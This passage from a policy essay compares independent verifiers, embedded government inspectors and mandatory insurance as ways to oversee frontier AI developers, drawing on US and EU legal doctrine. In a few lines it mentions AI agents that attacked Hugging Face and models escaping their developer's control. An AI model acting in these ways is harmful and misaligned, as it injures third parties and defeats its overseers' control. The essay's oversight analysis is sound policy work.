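A private organization can also act for the state in one task while remaining private in others. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the constitutional limits on searches to drug tests that private railroads gave their workers under federal rules. A compulsory IVO inspection could count as a government search for the same reason. The developer might then be entitled to take its objections to a neutral decision-maker before handing over records. This would protect it from abusive demands but could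 slow an urgent inquiry.

### Do private enforcers share the state's immunity?

American officials who violate someone's constitutional rights often have qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless the right was clearly established. Private people doing the state's work only sometimes get this protection.

In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), a prisoner in Tennessee sued guards who worked for a private prison company, saying they had injured him with tight restraints. The Supreme Court denied the guards qualified immunity by five votes to four. Immunity is meant partly to keep fear of lawsuits from making officials timid, but the majority thought competition would solve that problem for a private firm. A company whose guards were too timid could lose its contract to a rival, and insurance could cover the cost of lawsuits.

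The Court reached a different result in *Filarsky v. Delia* (2012). A California city had hired Filarsky, a private lawyer, to help investigate a firefighter it suspected of faking an illness. Filarsky ordered the man to bring building materials out of his house to show that he had not used them. The justices unanimously gave Filarsky the same immunity as the city employees he worked with. They reasoned that experts might otherwise refuse short public assignments for fear of being the only ones who could be sued.

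An IVO that competed for clients and worked with little supervision would resemble the prison company. Gillian Hadfield's regulatory markets depend on such competition, so her private regulators would have a weak claim to immunity. A university researcher who spent a week testing a model alongside a state's investigators would more closely resemble Filarsky.

Both cases involved people working for states or cities. The Supreme Court has largely barred constitutional damages claims against private contractors doing federal work, so a developer would usually have to rely on contract law, ordinary injury law or a right that Congress created.

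FINRA is better protected than either the guards or the lawyer. Courts generally treat it as private when brokers claim constitutional rights, yet appeals courts have given it absolute immunity from damages for its regulatory work. Congress should not give IVOs both protections. To shield them from ruinous claims, it could cap damages for honest mistakes but leave them fully liable for reckless ones.

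### Interested prosecutors

A private party with a stake in the outcome may not prosecute a crime in federal court. In *Young v. United States ex rel. Vuitton et Fils* (1987), Vuitton had obtained a court order against people selling fake Vuitton handbags. When its lawyers suspected that the sellers were violating the order, a judge appointed those lawyers to prosecute the sellers for criminal contempt. The Supreme Court overturned the convictions because a prosecutor must seek justice for the public, and Vuitton's lawyers also owed loyalty to Vuitton, which might want to use the threat of prison to win a better settlement.

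The rules are looser in civil cases. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that a Labor Department office could recover its costs from the child-labour fines it imposed, because no official personally profited. California's Supreme Court decided in 2010 that local governments could hire private lawyers in a nuisance case for a share of the money recovered, as long as government lawyers kept control of the case.

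An attorney general could therefore use an IVO's evidence against a developer, but would be unwise to let the IVO's lawyers run the case. The IVO would want to defend its original finding, even if new evidence cast doubt on it. A lawyer who also worked for a competing developer would have an even clearer conflict of interest.

### Europe's Meroni doctrine

European law limits how much discretion an authority may delegate to an outside body. The doctrine comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), in which an Italian steelmaker challenged a bill for its share of the cost of subsidizing imported scrap metal. The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let two private bodies run the subsidy scheme.

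The European Court of Justice annulled the decision. It held that a European institution cannot delegate powers it does not have, and that a body receiving its powers must meet the same duties as the institution, such as giving reasons and accepting review by a court. The institution may delegate clearly defined executive tasks, but not discretion so broad that it amounts to making policy.

In 2014 the Court relaxed the doctrine a little for public agencies. It let the EU's securities regulator ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) in emergencies, because legislation set detailed conditions and judges could review the regulator's decisions.

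The AI Act's arrangements fit these limits because outsiders only test and warn, while the Commission decides. The Commission could probably also let a private laboratory decide whether a model had passed a precisely defined test, but it could not safely let the laboratory decide whether a model's benefits outweigh a catastrophic risk. American IVOs would have to make that judgment under the FRONTIER Act.

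### What each safeguard costs

| Safeguard | What it can do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports | Let outsiders compare a verifier's findings with later events | May reveal secrets or encourage vague writing |
| Appeals | Correct a mistake before it does lasting damage | Delay, and legal bills that a small verifier may be unable to pay |
| Conflict-of-interest and cooling-off rules | Keep people from judging a past or future employer | Shrink a small pool of experts |
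| Open records | Show what the regulator knew and when | Companies may volunteer less, and officials must spend time on redactions |
| Whistleblower protection | Lets a verifier's staff report a false pass | Investigators must sort out mistaken reports, and more people see secrets |
| Liability insurance | Pays victims when the verifier cannot | Premiums may exclude nonprofits, and insured firms may take less care |
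| Licence revocation | Removes a dishonest or incompetent verifier | Honest clients lose their verifier too |
| Expiry dates | Force a fresh look at a licence or an old audit | Repeated work, and gaps if a renewal is late |

Some of these burdens are modest. American law requires the lead partner on a company's audit to step aside after five years, and auditors generally must wait a year before taking a senior finance job at a client. Similar rules for AI evaluators could apply only to people who sign a report, so that they don't shrink the pool of evaluators too much.

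Existing law also gives whistleblowers some protection. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. It would not always help an IVO employee who believed that a lawful assessment was dangerously careless. An IVO statute could cover that case by naming an office to receive such reports and banning retaliation by the IVO or the developer.

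### Openness and confidentiality

Confidentiality that protects legitimate secrets also shields bad inspectors from scrutiny. The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records and would cover reports that IVOs sent to the Commerce Department. But it exempts confidential business information, and the Supreme Court read that exemption broadly in 2019, so the public might receive little more than the developer's own redacted version of a report.

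The board that inspects American companies' auditors publishes part of each inspection report but keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret for 12 months. If the firm fixes the problems in that time, the criticisms stay secret. This encourages firms to fix problems, but investors may rely on a weak auditor for a year without knowing it.

A year is too long for frontier AI, since a developer may release several models in that time. A regulator could allow 30 days for most faults and require immediate publication of the verdict, the tests the verifier ran, and how much of the relevant evidence it saw. The regulator could withhold the details of an attack while they remained dangerous. It should hear from the developer but decide itself what to withhold, because a company has an interest in hiding embarrassing findings as well as dangerous ones.

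### Independence and government control

A verifier also needs some protection from the government that licenses it. An administration could threaten to revoke the licence of a verifier that criticized a favoured company, or press a verifier to fail a company that had opposed the president.

Congress once tried to limit political pressure on regulators by creating commissions whose members the president could not easily dismiss. *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure* (Totenberg, 2026) reports that the Court struck down most of the protections for these agencies' independence in June 2026. A new AI commission would therefore probably be under the president's control. The nondelegation rulings require a private enforcer to work under an agency, so Congress cannot both give an IVO strong powers and free it from political supervision.

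The statute can still make interference harder to hide. A licence could last for a fixed term, and the agency could revoke it only for reasons listed in the statute. The agency would have to publish its evidence, and the IVO could appeal to a court. An official who overruled an IVO would have to give reasons in writing. The IVO should also have the right to send its original report to congressional committees, so that an official who rejected its conclusion could not keep the report from Congress.

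## Would government inspectors or insurers do better?

Government inspectors could probably get a dangerous release stopped more reliably than outside verifiers, because they would work for the officials who have the power to stop it. But the American agency that would employ many of them is small, and the White House can influence it. Insurers would risk their own money on each assessment, which gives them a good reason to look for faults that cause ordinary losses, but much less reason to prevent a catastrophe too large for them to pay for.

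| | Deputized outsiders | Government inspectors | Insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | The most experience with frontier models, in a few small organizations | Some skilled testers, but government pay makes hiring hard | Skilled at pricing risk; would have to hire AI specialists |
| Speed | Can start at once if the developer agrees | Need a law, money and recruits | Need clear liability rules and data on losses |
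| Who pays | Usually the developer | Taxpayers, or developers through compulsory fees | Developers, through premiums |
| Main threat to independence | Fear of losing a client | Political pressure and sympathy for the company | Competition for a few large customers |
| Power to stop a release | Can only warn officials | Their superiors can order a halt | Can refuse cover, which matters if the law requires it |

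### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. They released a draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The sponsors promise civil penalties, due process for companies and emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). States could adopt stricter rules.

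Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Testing before internal use matters because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

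The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully in charge of the work. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use this power to effectively ban fully automated AI research. The other bills would not give private verifiers any comparable power.

Most of these measures would not start for 18 months, although the Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, government evaluators would arrive around the end of 2028, about a year after Illinois's auditors start work. Until then, the Secretary could halt a model but would have few people inside the companies who could identify which one needed halting.

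### Amodei's proposal

Anthropic's Dario Amodei now wants Congress to require the kind of embedded evaluators he proposed in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists them among five principles for legislation. The other four are risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei still opposes a general pause, but he would let the government block risky training and would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

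Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators from outside organizations, whereas the SAFE AI Act's evaluators would work for the government. This difference matters most in a dispute, because a company can end a voluntary arrangement but could not dismiss a federal inspector.

### Inspectors who live near the plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed its own inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and it expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It normally assigns at least two resident inspectors to each site. It has long limited a posting to about seven years so that inspectors do not grow too close to the people they watch. Specialists from regional offices visit to examine particular systems.

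Federal rules require the plant to give these inspectors free office space and the same immediate access as its regular employees. Plant staff may not announce an inspector's arrival. The inspectors may not own shares in the companies their agency regulates. They cannot close a plant themselves, but they report to an agency that can.

The industry pays for nearly all of this through compulsory fees. This arrangement resembles the central fund in the Gujarat experiment, because a plant pays for its inspector but cannot choose or dismiss her.

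Resident inspectors still miss things. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the steel of the reactor's lid. Only a thin inner lining held back the high-pressure coolant. The corrosion had developed over years while inspectors worked at the site. A few months before the discovery, NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection, but the agency let it keep running until February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had made that decision largely to spare the owner money. A regulator can therefore go easy on a company even when the company does not pay the inspectors directly.

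Two resident inspectors per site, or 12 for the six companies in the White House accord, would almost certainly be too few. A reactor's design changes slowly and engineers know most of the ways it can fail, while an AI company may change its models and training methods every week. If each company needed ten evaluators with different skills, and each evaluator cost $500,000 a year including computing and support, the six companies would need 60 people at $30 million a year, which is very little compared with the companies' revenue.

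The NRC's rotation of inspectors would be harder to copy than its staffing. The NRC can move inspectors among more than 50 sites, but an AI inspector who changed posts would often go straight to a competitor of the last company she inspected, knowing its secrets. She would have to follow strict confidentiality rules, and would probably be banned from working for any of the companies for some time afterwards.

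### Does CAISI have enough people?

CAISI's current budget and headcount are unclear, but its known funding has been modest. In 2024 Congress let the government spend up to $10 million to set up its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. FedScoop reported that a draft bill from June 2026 would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, and that Congress had never formally authorized the organization. Even if the bill passed, Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

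CAISI's leadership has also been unsettled. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Fall resigned in July after three months and the head of CAISI's parent agency took over temporarily.

Understaffing can weaken a strict rule. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan that would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation missed its deadline. With too few testers, CAISI would miss many deadlines, and developers could release those models before their evaluations were finished.

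The institute nevertheless thinks that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier labs to assess. Britain's AI Security Institute offers some support for this view. It had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and a budget of roughly £66 million a year, so a government can recruit researchers if it pays enough and gives them interesting work. But British testers have relied mainly on developers' cooperation, so their record is weak evidence of how well they would do as inspectors whom companies had to admit.

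### Who would control the inspectors?

A government inspector may serve the politicians in power. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that some people were already worried about CAISI's connection to the White House. Officials at CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If evaluators inside five companies reported to that office, a president could learn a great deal about each company and use it to reward friends or punish critics.

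The government can also overreach when it has too little expertise. The Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable model after officials learned of a vulnerability involving it. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) takes no position on whether the controls were wise, but objects that the government had to improvise with powers Congress had not designed for frontier AI, and that Anthropic got no due process. Permanent inspectors might have warned officials earlier and given them less drastic options, but only a statute could have given Anthropic a hearing.

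A third worry is that an administration in a hurry might turn to the National Security Agency, which has some ability to evaluate models. The agency's work is largely secret, so the public could find it even harder to learn about an AI company's failures from the agency than from the company itself.

Supporters of government control reply that private checks cover only what companies allow. Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups made this point about voluntary commitments in their September letter to the Senate. The criticism applies fully to the White House accord, but less to a law that forces companies to admit outsiders. Even under such a law, the outsiders would still need an official to act on their warnings.

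### Leicht's case for outsiders with government backing

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wants the government to send private evaluators into the labs instead of its own staff. A few would always be present at each company, reading logs, following internal discussions and asking to speak to executives. Others would investigate incidents. Like Brundage and colleagues, he wants oversight to cover the whole company, since a dangerous decision about training may come long before any release.

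His argument has four parts:

- The government lacks enough people with the right skills, while outside evaluators already have them and can hire faster.
- Several departments want control of AI policy. An outside team could work for whichever one wins, whereas experts inside a department that loses may be sidelined with it.
- Evaluators already know the labs' safety staff, who would talk to them more freely than to a security agency.
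- Permanent access to a company is so intrusive that there should be some distance between the people who have it and the government.

The skills argument is the best of these for now, although even METR needed OpenAI's own model to read most of the evidence on the Hugging Face attack. Familiarity may help evaluators, but it could also make them reluctant to criticize the staff, as Edwards and Chiodo warned. Leicht accepts this risk and suggests rotating evaluators and building up more organizations. He also expects evaluators to become tougher once companies can no longer refuse them. Evidence from Gujarat suggests that auditors do change their behavior when their incentives change, but the plants there had also lost the power to choose and pay them.

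Leicht would prefer a statute but doubts that Congress will pass one soon. He would therefore begin with requests from the White House, which companies would be reluctant to refuse for fear of the consequences. He admits that this approach is "objectionable" and leaves much to the executive. It also undermines his fourth argument, because an evaluator whose access depends on a White House request is not very distant from the White House. Officials could stop making requests on behalf of an organization whose findings they disliked.

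### Insurers would have money at stake

The AI Frontiers essay on mandatory insurance, republished by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes replacing developer-paid verifiers with insurers, which lose money when they are wrong. Developers would have to carry liability insurance. Before selling a policy, the insurer would assess how likely the developer was to cause harm, then charge more for greater risk, demand better safeguards or refuse cover.

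An insurer that passes a dangerous model has to pay the claims itself, whereas a verifier's loss from the same mistake depends on whether a regulator is willing to revoke its licence.

Insurance can also strengthen a developer's weak incentives to prevent disasters. A company that would go bankrupt or expects a government rescue after a disaster would not bear the full cost of causing one. Managers may also care more about this year's release than about a lawsuit in ten years. A yearly premium makes the company pay for some of that risk now. LawAI adds that an insurer covering many customers gains from safety measures that no single customer would pay for, just as an insurer covering a neighbourhood benefits when one fire-resistant house protects the houses around it. An insurer of several AI developers might fund research on safeguards that all of them could use.

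Oversight by insurers depends on liability law. If victims cannot win in court, the insurer has nothing to pay and little reason to investigate. The SAFE AI Act would help by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

### Have insurers made people safer before?

Insurers have sometimes been effective inspectors. Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured. New England's factory mutuals, insurers that mill owners jointly owned, pressed their members to install sprinklers. Boilers exploded and mills burned often enough for these companies to learn which precautions worked.

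In other markets, insurers have done little more than set a price. The law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in the business of insuring company directors against lawsuits and found that insurers hardly monitored the companies' behavior. Cyber insurance is a closer comparison. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means to verify customers' security. CSIS sees the same weakness in AI insurance, because insurers often cannot tell which models a customer uses or whether its claimed safeguards exist. A law could give insurers access to frontier developers, but they would then need the same scarce experts as everyone else.

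Some insurers would prefer to avoid the business. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Another insurer, Mosaic, called the technology too much of a "black box". If Congress required developers to carry insurance that nobody would sell, it would unintentionally ban frontier development.

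### Losses no insurer could pay

Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, and its insurance pays at most $1 billion. The expected loss to society is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to lose only $1 million. Inspections that cost $5 million a year and halved the risk would cut society's expected loss by $50 million a year but the insurer's by only $500,000, so the insurer would not pay for them.

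The insurer would also struggle to know that the chance was 1 in 1,000. Six developers operating for five years provide 30 developer-years of experience. If the true yearly risk per developer were 1 in 1,000, the chance of no disaster in that time would be about 97%. If the risk were ten times greater, it would still be about 74%. A clean record is therefore weak evidence for the lower estimate, and an underwriter could earn bonuses for years by charging too little.

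American nuclear law spreads the cost of a major accident across the industry. A plant owner buys about $500 million of private insurance, and if damages exceed that, every reactor operator has to contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Federal law caps the industry's liability at around that total. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost about $190 billion, roughly 12 times the American cap.

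Catastrophe bonds could provide some additional cover. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that investors put money into a separate legal entity and receive regular payments from the developer, but lose money if a defined AI catastrophe occurs. Regulators could make such cover a condition of a developer's licence. But investors worldwide held only about $50–60 billion of catastrophe bonds, covering all hazards, in 2025.

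Trout (2024) instead proposes a compulsory government scheme, the AI Disaster Insurance Program. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, and independent experts would model risks and research safety. A government can absorb a bigger loss than any insurer. However, Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, a measure of computing power that accounts for improvements in algorithms. Two developers using the same effective compute would then pay the same fee, even if one was far more careless, unless the agency also inspected them and adjusted the fee.

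Mandatory insurance could still work well for smaller harms. Wolf River Electric, a solar-panel installer, sued Google for $110 million, saying that search results had cost it sales. Insurers can pay claims of that size, and if such claims become common, insurers will also learn what causes them.

### Outsiders investigate, officials decide

Many American proposals, like the FRONTIER Act, use private investigators but leave decisions to the government. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), published earlier by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, describes a similar mix, with outside audits backed by Commerce Department rules, civil penalties and injunctions. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes adding a central body to accredit and fund evaluators so that they don't depend on developers for money.

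Such a design can still leave officials with little power. Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

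Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The word "imminent" supports that criticism. If an evaluator found a 2% chance that a model would help someone cause an epidemic within a year, a court could decide that the risk was serious but not imminent. Clear limits protect companies from the kind of improvised order that LawAI criticized, but a hearing and a quick appeal could do that without such a high threshold.

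Legislators also have to decide what happens when an assessment is late. If the developer may release the model anyway, it has a reason to hand over documents slowly. If it must wait, an understaffed or hostile agency can block a product by doing nothing. A fairer rule would let the developer release the model after the deadline unless the evaluator showed that the developer had caused the delay, or an official gave written reasons for a short extension.

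The SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay leaves room for combining outside teams with government inspectors, which none of these plans spells out. The Commerce Department could pay outside teams to work inside the largest developers from the start, with a legal right of entry, while it recruited its own inspectors. The outside teams could train those recruits, who could later recheck the teams' work.
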